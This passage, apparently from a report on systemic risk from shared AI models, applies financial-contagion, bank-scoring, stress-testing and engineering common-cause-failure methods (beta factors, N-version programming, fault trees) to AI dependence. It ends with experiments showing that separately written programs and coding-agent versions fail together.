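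Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, whatever the accuracy of the human evaluators, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
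- The firm that hires second does better on average when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

These conditions hold for some standard models of ranking errors but not for all. In the well-known Plackett–Luce model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and firms should use the most accurate ranking. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small, so a much more accurate algorithm would still be worth sharing. In one case with three candidates, total welfare fell by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it.

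The 2021 paper left open how bad the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that firms choosing selfishly achieve at least half of the best possible total value, for any number of firms and algorithms. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The result holds if no candidate has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

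The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best possible arrangement. Under the actual choices, earlier firms will already have hired some of the people whom later firms would hire in the best arrangement. If those people account for at least half of the best total value, the actual choices achieve at least half of it. If they account for less, more than half of that total was still available when the later firms' turns came, and the firms could have obtained it by switching to the advice they would have used in the best arrangement. Since no firm could do better by switching, their actual choices must already yield at least that much.

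Kleinberg and colleagues call the answer reassuring, and it mostly is for ordinary errors. But the guarantee gradually weakens as rankings become more likely to put some pairs of candidates in the wrong order, and if that bias can be arbitrarily strong, the loss has no limit. This kind of systematic bias is what people worry about with a popular screening tool.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, also model applicants' preferences. Many firms compete for many applicants. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimated ability is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. In a monoculture, all the firms use the same estimate for each applicant. Otherwise, each firm makes its own estimate, with independent errors.

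When firms estimate ability independently, an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly enough. Each estimate may be poor, but with many firms, an able applicant's best score will almost always beat a weaker applicant's best score, as long as very large errors are rare enough. Nearly all the jobs therefore go to the most able applicants. Firms that share one estimate lose this benefit and hire worse people on average.

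But applicants who are hired do better in the monoculture. Anyone above the cutoff at one firm is above it at all of them, so every successful applicant gets their first choice. The total number hired stays the same because the number of jobs is fixed. The people who lose out are mainly able applicants whom the shared algorithm underrates. Some of them face a trade-off, because a shared algorithm gives them a better chance of getting their favourite job but a worse chance of getting any job.

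A regulator that counted only the applicants rejected everywhere would therefore see no change in this market. To find the harm, it would have to compare the abilities of rejected applicants with those of people hired, which is difficult because nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have performed. In lending, by contrast, the number of successful applicants isn't fixed, so a shared algorithm could also increase the number of people every lender refuses.

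In these models, an exposure is a decision that relies on the shared ranking, a loss is the difference between the person hired and the better one missed, and a buffer is an independent second opinion. A second opinion adds little protection if recruiters ask the same chatbot for advice, because it is not independent. The models depend on competition for a limited pool, so they apply to hiring and university admissions but not to a clinic that sorts its own patients.

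### Contagion through a network

*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) starts with two banks. The first has lent 1 unit to the second and has other assets worth 0.5. The second bank's investments then fall in value from 1.5 to 0.5, so it can repay only half of its debt. This reduces the first bank's worth from 1.5 to 1, even though its other assets have kept their value. If bankruptcy also costs the second bank 0.5 in legal and other expenses, it repays nothing and the first bank is left with 0.5.

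Real networks contain long and circular chains, so Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2012), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, use a dependency matrix to trace them. One of their examples has three firms that own parts of one another:

| Owner | Share of firm 1 | Share of firm 2 | Share of firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | – | 75% | 75% |
| Firm 2 | 85% | – | 10% |
| Firm 3 | 10% | 0% | – |
| Outside shareholders | 5% | 25% | 15% |

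Firm 2 owns only 10% of firm 3 but is much more exposed to it than that, because it also has an indirect stake through firm 1. Of each dollar that firm 3 earns, 10 cents go directly to firm 2 and 75 cents go to firm 1, which passes 85% of its share, or almost 64 cents, on to firm 2. Some of that money then returns to firm 1, which owns most of firm 2, and is divided again. Once the whole dollar has reached outside shareholders, those of firm 2 have 66 cents.

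The matrix does this calculation for every pair of firms. If C is the table of cross-holdings and Ĉ is a diagonal matrix of the outside shareholders' portions, the dependency matrix is A = Ĉ(I − C)⁻¹. The inverse equals I + C + C² + C³ + …, which adds up every route through the network, however long.

Elliott and colleagues model a cascade by giving each firm a failure threshold and a failure cost. When a firm's value drops below the threshold, it suddenly loses more, as an airline does when it can't pay for fuel and has to ground its planes. In a simple case, two firms each own half of the other, so two thirds of each firm's value ultimately comes from its own assets and one third from the other's. Both the threshold and the failure cost are 50. If the firms' assets are worth 45 and 57, their values are 49 and 53, and the first firm fails. The second bears a third of the failure cost, which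 lowers its value from 53 to about 36, so it fails too. In a larger network, a computer repeats this step until no other firm fails. A regulator can then set one firm's failure cost to zero and rerun the calculation to see which other firms a rescue would save.

For AI, an entry in the table would be the share of an organisation's work that relies on a given supplier. Suppose a hospital uses one AI company directly for 10% of its work. Another 75% runs on a records system, and 85% of that system's functions depend on the same AI company. The hospital's total exposure is then 10% plus 64% (85% of 75%), or about 74%. The threshold would be the point where the hospital has to turn patients away rather than work more slowly, and its buffer would be how far above that point it normally operates.

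This is a useful way to find hidden dependency, but losses add up differently in AI. In finance, creditors divide a loss among themselves, and Jackson and Pernoud note that, without bankruptcy costs, a chain of defaults adds nothing to the original fall in value. When an AI model is faulty, each of a thousand clinics using it can lose a full day's work, and a new customer adds to the total harm without reducing anyone else's loss. An AI version of the matrix would have to let total losses grow with the number of customers.

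That affects one of Elliott and colleagues' main results, which is that spreading exposures more widely first makes cascades worse and then makes them less severe. With very few links, a failure can't spread far. With a moderate number, failures spread widely because the network is connected and each firm still depends heavily on a few others. With many links, each exposure is too small to bring a firm down. A clinic gets this last benefit if it divides its work among ten suppliers, but not if a supplier it relies on gains ten times as many customers.

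Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that dense connections between financial institutions absorb small shocks but spread large ones. Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), in the *Online Appendix* to their paper, simulated 100 organisations with shared exposures, so that some lost value at the same time. A fairly low correlation between the losses was enough for small shocks to have very unpredictable results, often with many failures. This suggests that anyone studying cascades between AI users should also ask whether those users share a model, because similar users may be close to failing at the same time.

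The appendix also describes a perverse incentive. If one firm's collapse would cost its partners a lot, they may pay to save it, so a firm can gain by making its own failure more expensive for them. An AI supplier could have a similar incentive. The harder it is for hospitals to leave, the stronger the case for a public rescue if the supplier runs out of money, so the supplier has little reason to make leaving easy.

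### Scoring systemically important banks

Since a full map of a network is hard to get, bank supervisors also rely on a simpler score. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) uses thirteen indicators in five categories. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by a worldwide total, then average the results with equal weight for each category. The Basel Committee (2025), which designed the method, publishes the totals so that others can check the scores.

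A higher score puts a bank in a higher group, or "bucket", where it must hold more capital. According to S&P Global (2025), the first three of the five buckets require an extra 1%, 1.5% and 2%. Bank of America moved up to the third bucket in 2025, while Deutsche Bank moved down to the first.

Each category has a possible AI counterpart, though most of the figures don't exist yet:

| Category | Example for a bank | Possible figure for an AI model |
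|---|---|---|
| Size | Total loans and other exposures | Number of decisions that use the model |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed to and by other financial firms | Number of other suppliers' products that run on it |
| Substitutability | Share of payments it processes | Essential work that users could not move within a day |
| Complexity | Hard-to-value assets | Number of tools and data sources it can act through |
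| Activity across borders | Claims on foreign customers | Essential services abroad that use it |

Averaging could understate the importance of specialist AI models. Suppose a general chatbot handles 40% of all AI queries in a country but only 2% of its hospital scans, while a specialist model handles 0.1% of queries and 30% of scans. With equal weights, the chatbot scores 21% and the specialist about 15%, although losing the specialist might do much more harm. Scoring each sector separately would avoid this. Multiplying size by the difficulty of replacement would also make sense, since a model that everyone can replace in a minute should score close to zero however many people use it.

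Supervisors and researchers also have measures that account for a bank's position in the network. *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* calls DebtRank probably the most important of these. It estimates how much of the network's total value would be affected, directly or indirectly, if one institution got into trouble. A small bank can rank highly if large banks depend on it, and so could a little-known company whose software connects many applications to their AI models.

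It is harder to decide what to require of a model that scores highly on system-wide importance. Extra capital protects a bank's creditors because their losses are in money. If a model's failure closes a clinic, an AI company with plenty of money can pay compensation, but it can't use money to reopen the clinic that afternoon. The closest counterparts to a capital buffer are an older version of the model kept ready to run, spare computing capacity, and clinic staff who can still sort messages by hand. Users therefore have to maintain much of the buffer themselves.

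Large banks also write "living wills", plans for closing the bank without bringing down others. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) classes these with tools that protect a whole sector, and observes that most current AI governance resembles the tools that protect one bank at a time. Its proposal covers systems that AI developers use internally, but a living will seems at least as useful for a model that hospitals rely on. The plan could specify who would keep the model running, for how long, and how users would move to another.

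### Stress tests

A stress test estimates how banks would fare in a specified disaster. A supervisor describes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. Each bank estimates its losses, and the supervisor checks whether it would have enough capital left. In a system-wide test, the supervisor also works out how the banks' reactions would affect one another.

The same steps could apply to the thousand clinics. Suppose 400 of them use one model, and it stops working for a day. Of those 400, 220 have a second model ready, and the other 180 have no fallback and close. If the open clinics can absorb the patients of up to 300 closed ones, the system passes the test. But if the 220 clinics all switch to the same second provider and it stops responding under the load, all 400 are closed and the system fails. The first calculation leaves this out, just as a bank's own stress test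 can leave out the effect of every bank selling the same assets.

A scenario in which the model gives wrong answers needs different measurements. If the model gives unsafe advice to 1% of patients, each of the 400 clinics sees 50 patients a day, and nobody notices for three days, then 600 patients receive unsafe advice. Fast detection is the buffer here, and halving the detection time would halve the number of patients affected.

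Supervisors can also run a reverse stress test, in which they start with the system's failure and work back to what could have caused it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends this for AI agents, because an attacker who adapts to a system's defences may do something that has never happened before. In the clinic example, supervisors would look for any single event that could close more than 300 clinics. They might find that the failure of a shared cloud company or login service could do this, as well as the failure of a shared model.

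Stress tests suit AI better than methods that need a long history of failures, but they depend on people's imagination and honesty. A clinic may report that nurses can take over from an AI tool when none of them has done so for two years, so a test should sometimes include switching the tool off.

### How far the analogy holds

Bank failures are easier to model because they happen through things an accountant can measure. A loan has an amount, a date and a legal owner, and losses on different loans can be added together because they are all in money. AI errors spread through decisions. For example, a triage tool might wrongly record that a patient has no heart trouble, and another clinic's tool might then treat that record as fact. Neither clinic owes the other anything, so no account would show the connection. It is also unclear how to add the harm of wrongly rejecting a job applicant to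 the harm of a delayed diagnosis.

Hacker and colleagues make the related objection that it is harder to see how the parts of AI systems fit together than it is in finance, and that AI is more prone to feedback loops, in which a system's output changes the conditions it later responds to. They recommend drawing on the wider study of complex systems as well as on finance. This seems right for slow social effects, but a hospital doesn't need a theory of complex systems to work out what it would lose in an outage.

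AI is in some ways easier to protect than a banking system. A model provider can restore an earlier version of a faulty model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, whereas a bank can't cancel a bad loan. Loss of confidence alone can also bring down a sound bank, but not a sound model. Glasserman and Young's *Contagion in Financial Networks* describes the collapse of Lehman Brothers as partly the result of a run, in which lenders withdrew their funding. The nearest AI counterpart to a run is a rush to the same backup provider.

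Restoring an old version depends on somebody noticing the fault. It doesn't help patients who have already taken a wrong dose, or remove errors that the model has written into records. A rollback therefore protects very well against an obvious fault but poorly against an error that goes unnoticed for months.

Losses usually take days or longer to pass from bank to bank, so officials may have time to arrange a rescue, but an AI model update can reach every user within hours, before any supervisor could run a cascade calculation. Models also change often, so a correlation measured last year may not describe this year's versions.

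The biggest obstacle to applying these methods to AI is that most AI exposures are unrecorded, whereas banks have to report their large exposures to supervisors. Nobody can therefore fill in a dependency matrix for AI or calculate a reliable importance score. A stress test can begin with much less data. A supervisor could choose one widely used model, ask hospitals and their vendors what would stop working if the model did, and treat every "don't know" as an exposure.

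## Models from engineering: shared causes of failure and dependency analysis

Engineers rarely rely on a single component for anything important. A nuclear reactor has several cooling pumps so that it stays safe if one fails, but the spares are useless if one flood stops them all. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guidance on this problem to a 1975 US reactor safety study. The methods that followed estimate how much protection a backup gives. A hospital would want such an estimate before paying for a second AI model in case the first fails.

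### The beta factor

The beta factor is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default way to model common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems.

Suppose a clinic has one AI tool rate each message and another check the rating, and each misses 1% of the urgent ones. If the misses are independent, both tools miss 0.01%, or one urgent message in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each tool's misses have a shared cause, so the beta factor is 0.1:

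- The shared cause defeats both tools on 0.1% of urgent messages.
- Each tool misses another 0.9% for reasons of its own, so both do so by coincidence on 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%.
- Together, both tools miss about 0.108%, some eleven times the independent figure.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A third tool with the same weakness would only lower the figure to about 0.100%, although three independent tools would miss one message in a million. Halving the beta factor for the two existing tools would lower the figure to 0.059%, so the clinic would gain more by making them less alike than by buying a third.

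Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, estimate a beta factor for AI systems that review other AI systems. They start from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families counted as only about two independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 and, if each judge misses one fault in ten, a beta factor of about 0.46. Under IEC 61508, the expected beta factor for electronic components of deliberately different design is between 0.005 and 0.05. With a beta factor of 0.46, the clinic's two tools would both miss about 0.46% of urgent messages, 46 times the rate if their failures were independent.

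Ghanem and Al-Bander call this transfer indicative because the judges were grading text, not auditing. It is also an upper limit, since misses can be correlated without a cause that defeats every reviewer.

The beta factor becomes less reliable as the number of components grows, because very different patterns of failure can produce the same dependence between pairs. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of a 30-component system in which every pair of components has the same beta factor. In its most stressed scenario, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranges from about 2 to 15, depending on the model.

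*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 language models it studied got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, about twice what statistical models predicted from how often pairs of language models failed together. The count is small, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. Still, a regulator who measured only how often pairs of models fail together could underestimate the chance that all of them fail at once.

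### Why separately written programs fail together

The beta factor assumes that a shared cause exists. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together even if they have only the task in common. The paper studied N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs for one task and a computer takes the majority answer.

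Let q(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. The chance that two versions both fail follows in three steps:

1. On any particular input, two versions written without contact fail independently, so both fail with probability q(x)².
2. Averaging over all the inputs the system receives gives E[q²].
3. By the definition of variance, E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

The term (E[q])² is the probability that two versions both fail, assuming independence. Var(q) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it can't be negative. The versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for real tasks.

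Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, each version fails independently on a hard input with probability q = 0.1, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs. Both fail on 10% × 0.1², or 0.1%, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 1% to 10%. If every version instead failed on the same 1% of inputs, a second version would add no protection.

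In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average version fails on two in 10,000 inputs, and the designer wants fewer than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but the designer needs seventeen when some inputs are harder than others. Adding versions can also make failure more likely. On an input that 60% of versions get wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single version, and the vote of a very large group is almost always wrong.

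The same mathematics should apply to AI models from different companies. A heart attack that the patient describes as indigestion is hard for every company's triage tool to recognize. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment found this kind of joint failure in programs written by people, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found it in programs written by AI.

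The formula is hard to use for ordinary software because, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), nobody can estimate the variance for a new system without many separately written versions of it. This is less of an obstacle with AI, because a hospital could run thirty models on the same thousand old messages in an afternoon. It would still need to know the right answers, and models that share training data or derive from the same earlier model are not really separate versions.

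### Deliberately different methods

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input's difficulty is q_A under one method and q_B under the other, and both versions fail with probability E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B). The covariance can be negative, so two versions can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

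To see this, suppose each method finds 10% of inputs hard and fails on a tenth of those. The chance of joint failure depends on how far the hard inputs overlap:

| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 0.1% | Ten times as often |
| 5% | 0.05% | Five times as often |
| 1% | 0.01% | The same |
| None | Never | Better |

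Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. But they expect different methods to have at least somewhat different weaknesses, so two versions built with different, equally good methods should fail together less often than two built with the same method. They also report a rule for systems that work as long as any one version does. If a designer wants five versions and has three equally good methods, using them twice, twice and once is better than using one of them three times.

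The rule doesn't hold for majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues note that three versions built with different methods can be less reliable than three built with the same one, even if all the methods are equally good on average. The quality of each method also matters. In the example above, two versions built with method A fail together on 0.1% of inputs. If the second version instead comes from a weaker method that fails on a fifth of A's hard inputs, joint failures double to 0.2%, however different its other mistakes are.

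In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three small AI models of unequal quality read official hazard warnings for nine chemicals. The best model made no errors in 90 attempts, the middle one failed 7 times in 87, and the weakest failed 30 times in 90. The majority vote failed once in 90 attempts, so it protected against the weaker models but did not clearly beat the best one. That failure occurred when one model's answer never arrived, so the remaining two had to agree. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculate that if the voting software failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Nine chemicals are too few to rank the arrangements reliably, but a buyer should compare the vote with the best single model rather than the average one.

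For an AI system, a truly different method might be a person or a fixed rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend using a conventional program, rather than another model, for the most important checks. In a clinic, this could be a rule that sends every message mentioning chest pain to a nurse. The rule doesn't depend on the AI tool's training data, but both would fail if the paragraph mentioning chest pain were cut off before the message reached them.

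### What a shared dataset cannot provide

If errors come from the data, buying separately trained models may not stop them from failing together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how well several models trained on one dataset can avoid all failing on the same person. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer a loan, they measure the chance that every model is wrong about a given person.

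Some errors come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values. Training more models with new random choices can then make it much less likely that all of them are wrong about the same person. Cohen and colleagues prove this for "replicable" learning methods, in which a new sample of data rarely changes the answer if the random choices stay the same. Suppose a single model is wrong about an applicant with probability q, and a new sample changes the answer with probability at most ρ. Then, for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)^k. With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, the chance that three models are all wrong is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of samples.

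Other errors come from the sample. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to a group whose members are good borrowers but look unusual on paper. A sample of 1,000 past borrowers has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, every bank's model may reject the whole group, and training more models on the same sample won't help. A sample of about 4,600 would reduce the chance to 1%, and one of 9,200 to 0.01%.

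Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every learning method needs this extra data. They warn that in such cases running several models gives "false security" unless the data are also independent. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the missing group is an input that nearly every version fails on.

One remedy is to divide the data between models. If two banks have a fixed number of records between them, training a separate model on each half can produce fewer joint errors than training one model on all the records for both banks. The proven advantage is modest and applies only when at least one of the candidate rules fits the data perfectly. Cohen and colleagues consider dividing the data more practical than making the learning method replicable when there are only a few banks, because replicability takes a lot of data.

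Cohen and colleagues leave much of the analysis of shared pretrained components to future work, and their proofs cover yes-or-no classifiers, whereas language models produce open-ended text. The proofs therefore don't settle how much leading AI models have in common. But the argument about missing data seems likely to apply to language models too. If two companies train on the same web pages and those pages leave out a rare disease, a hospital that buys from both companies gets no more information about the disease than a hospital that buys from only one of them.

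### Fault trees and cut sets

All of these formulas estimate how often failures coincide without identifying the cause. To map the causes, an engineer can build a fault tree, starting with the event to prevent and working back through what could lead to it. Causes are joined with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough.

Take a firm that answers customers using supplier A's model and switches to supplier B's if A's stops working. Both suppliers run on the same cloud. The tree has three statements:

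- The firm cannot answer customers if A is unavailable AND B is unavailable.
- A is unavailable if A's own service fails OR the cloud fails.
- B is unavailable if B's own service fails OR the cloud fails.

A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the event at the top of the tree. It is minimal if removing any one of those failures would prevent the event. This tree has two minimal cut sets: failure of the cloud alone, and failure of both A's and B's own services.

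If each supplier's own service is down 1% of the time and the shared cloud 0.1%, the firm is cut off about 0.11% of the time. An analyst who treated the suppliers' outages as independent would get 0.012%, about a ninth of the true figure. Adding a third supplier on the same cloud would reduce the true figure only to about 0.10%. Moving B to an equally reliable second cloud would reduce it to the analyst's 0.012%.

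The software that switches from A to B also belongs in the tree, and it may form another cut set of one. Analysts also have to decide which components could share a cause that is missing from the tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI, a group might be models with the same ancestor, or services that receive updates on the same day. Analysts then replace each component in a group with an OR gate that combines its own failures with the shared ones, as PTC's software manual *Common Cause Analysis* describes. Grouping too freely can exaggerate the risk, and the NRC warns that uncertainty about common causes can lead analysts to overestimate it.

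A wrong answer needs a different tree from an outage, because A's errors don't trigger the switch to B.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies cut sets to groups of AI agents that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a copy of a database. Suppose an action needs approval from three of five agents, and three of the agents read the same out-of-date status report. That single fault can be enough to get the action approved. The paper proves that a group of any size can have this weakness. Adding voters while still requiring three approvals doesn't fix it, because the original three can still approve the action by themselves.

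They also show why varying the models may matter less than varying the evidence. If three different models read the same faulty report, all three can be wrong. If three copies of one model read separate reports, two reports must be faulty before a majority is wrong, provided the model itself has no relevant flaw. A hospital worried about both faulty reports and model flaws would need to vary the evidence and the models.

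### Surviving the loss of any one component

Power-grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires a grid with N components in service to keep supplying customers after losing any one of them. Operators simulate the loss of each major line, transformer and generator to check whether it would overload the remaining components. After a real loss, they rearrange the grid so that it could survive another.

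A system passes this test if its fault tree has no cut set with only one member. That makes the rule attractive for AI, because applying it takes a list of dependencies but no failure rates. A firm could test itself in four steps:

1. List everything whose loss might stop an essential service, including models, clouds, login services and connecting software.
2. Switch off each one in turn at a busy time, with staff ready to restore it.
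3. Measure how much essential work continues and how long the changeover takes.
4. Fix any loss that takes the service below an agreed minimum, and repeat the test whenever a supplier or a major component changes.

As in the clinics' stress test, a sector can fail even if every firm in it passes. Suppose three AI providers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of the AI work in a country's hospitals, and each can take on 20% more than usual. A single hospital that tests its backup will find enough spare capacity. But if the largest provider stops, the other two can take on only 12% of the sector's usual AI work, leaving staff to do 28%. To cover the full 40%, each remaining provider would need about 67% spare capacity. That much idle computing may cost more than training staff to do the most urgent tasks by hand.

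Analysts also have to decide what counts as one component. Grid planners may treat the loss of two power lines on the same tower as a single failure, because one accident can bring down both. Similarly, a hospital should treat several versions of a model as one component if a flaw in the model they were all derived from could force the hospital to stop using all of them.

Operators must also be able to tell when a system has failed. In August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators did not realise that power lines were failing, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A model that gives wrong answers without triggering an alarm creates the same problem. To test for this, an organisation could plant a known error in a copy of the system and measure how long staff take to notice it and stop using the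 model.

### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, argues that systems with two features will have serious accidents however well people run them. The first feature is complexity, which means that small failures interact in ways nobody expects. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow thought societies should radically redesign or give up such technologies where the possible harm was catastrophic.

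Two clinics might each use an AI agent that transfers patients when the wait gets too long. On a busy day, the first agent sends a patient to the second clinic, whose agent sends the patient straight back. Both agents are doing what their designers intended, so a fault tree that lists only broken components would miss this accident. Tests of either agent alone would probably miss it too.

Perrow's argument is also a reason not to keep adding backups. A backup makes a system more complex, can make staff less careful, and may tempt managers to run the system harder. A nurse who knows two AI tools have rated a message may not read it closely.

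Nancy Leveson, the engineer from the 1986 experiment, agrees that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but denies that they make accidents inevitable. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which designers identify a system's dangerous states, set limits that keep it out of them, and give someone the information and authority to enforce those limits. For the two clinics, a rule that no patient may be transferred twice without a person's approval would be enough.

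Dobbe, who applies Leveson's approach to AI, stresses that safety is not the same as reliability. Both transfer agents, for example, were perfectly reliable. Because Dobbe treats safety as a property of the whole system, "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction on this view. That seems too strong, because a model's developer can remove some dangers for every user.

Leveson's method suggests practical controls for a shared model, such as releasing updates to a few users first. Suppose a faulty update makes a triage tool rate some chest pain as non-urgent. If the provider sends the update to only 10 of 1,000 clinics for the first three days, and each clinic sees 50 patients a day, the fault can affect messages from at most 1,500 patients in that time, rather than 150,000. But the control works only if someone notices the fault before the wider release. If the fault affects one patient in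 10,000, the chance that it appears during those three days is about 14%.

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to test because it doesn't specify how often they will happen. An accident once a century might be acceptable for a scheduling service but not for a reactor. Leveson's approach is more useful to a designer, and commercial aviation suggests that people can make a complex technology very safe. But her approach needs a controller, and although a hospital can control its own agents and a provider can control its updates, at present nobody has the authority to limit how many hospitals depend on one model. Designers must also anticipate a danger before they can control it, so it still makes sense to loosen the coupling, as Perrow advises, for instance by making agents wait before they take irreversible steps.

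### The missing data

Nuclear engineers can put numbers into these models because their industry has spent decades collecting them. For the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the reports that power plants file about equipment failures, pick out those with a shared cause, and enter them into a common database. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on the most recent 15 years of records. AI has nothing comparable:

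| What the models need | What exists for AI |
|---|---|
| How often each component fails | Records of some outages, but few of wrong answers |
| How often failures share a cause | Estimates from test questions, which may not match real work |
| Which inputs are hard, and how common they are | Usage logs, mostly private and without the right answers |
| Who depends on which model, cloud and software | Partial maps, since many buyers don't know what their products run on |

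More records would solve only part of the problem. Tunctürk and colleagues note that an AI agent doesn't come with a data sheet of failure rates, as a pump does, and its failure rate changes with the mix of questions people ask. To be 95% confident that a shared failure happens less than once every three years, an engineer would need about nine years of records without one, and few AI models stay in use nearly that long.

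A dependency map is much easier to obtain, and surveys have begun to collect some of the information it requires. It would also be useful on its own. An engineer who knows that a hospital's two suppliers run on the same cloud can identify the single point of failure without knowing how often the cloud goes down.

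## Experiments on whether different AI models fail together

AI has no long record of failures like the nuclear industry's, but researchers can produce failures on purpose. They give several programs or models the same tasks, count how often each one fails, and calculate how often they would fail together if their failures were independent. If they actually fail together much more often, a second program or model is a poorer backup than its own failure rate suggests.

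### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment of this kind predates modern AI. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for the same task, which was to read a set of radar points, check fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

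Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed more than once in a thousand tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

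The shared failures involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

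Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Their original paper says that voting might still be worthwhile, though less reliable than the theory predicted, and that the result might not extend to other programs.

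### AI agents repeat the experiment

Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

Over the million tests, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, including all of those written by OpenAI's Codex. But two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Most of the expected overlap comes from one poor version that failed 10,469 times and would often have failed alongside another by chance. The gap was much wider among the 13 versions written in Pascal, where two or more failed together on 419 tests, compared with an expected 2.7.

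Versions from different companies' agents often failed the same tests. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of versions from different agents in which both versions had failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two versions failed exactly the same tests.

Most of the faulty versions contained the same geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much bigger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, if three points lie almost in a line, two units from end to end, with the middle point a tenth of a unit off the line, they fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

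Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

That average probably overstates the benefit. The version with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the 387, and two better versions can outvote it. The other published totals fit a pattern in which eighteen versions all fail on the same 419 tests. Any group of three that includes at least two of those eighteen fails on all 419, and there are 5,406 such groups, nearly all the groups that ever failed. On this reading, voting almost eliminated the unusual errors but did little about the shared one. A version picked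 at random has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared mistake, and a random group of three still has a 31% chance that at least two of its versions contain it.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

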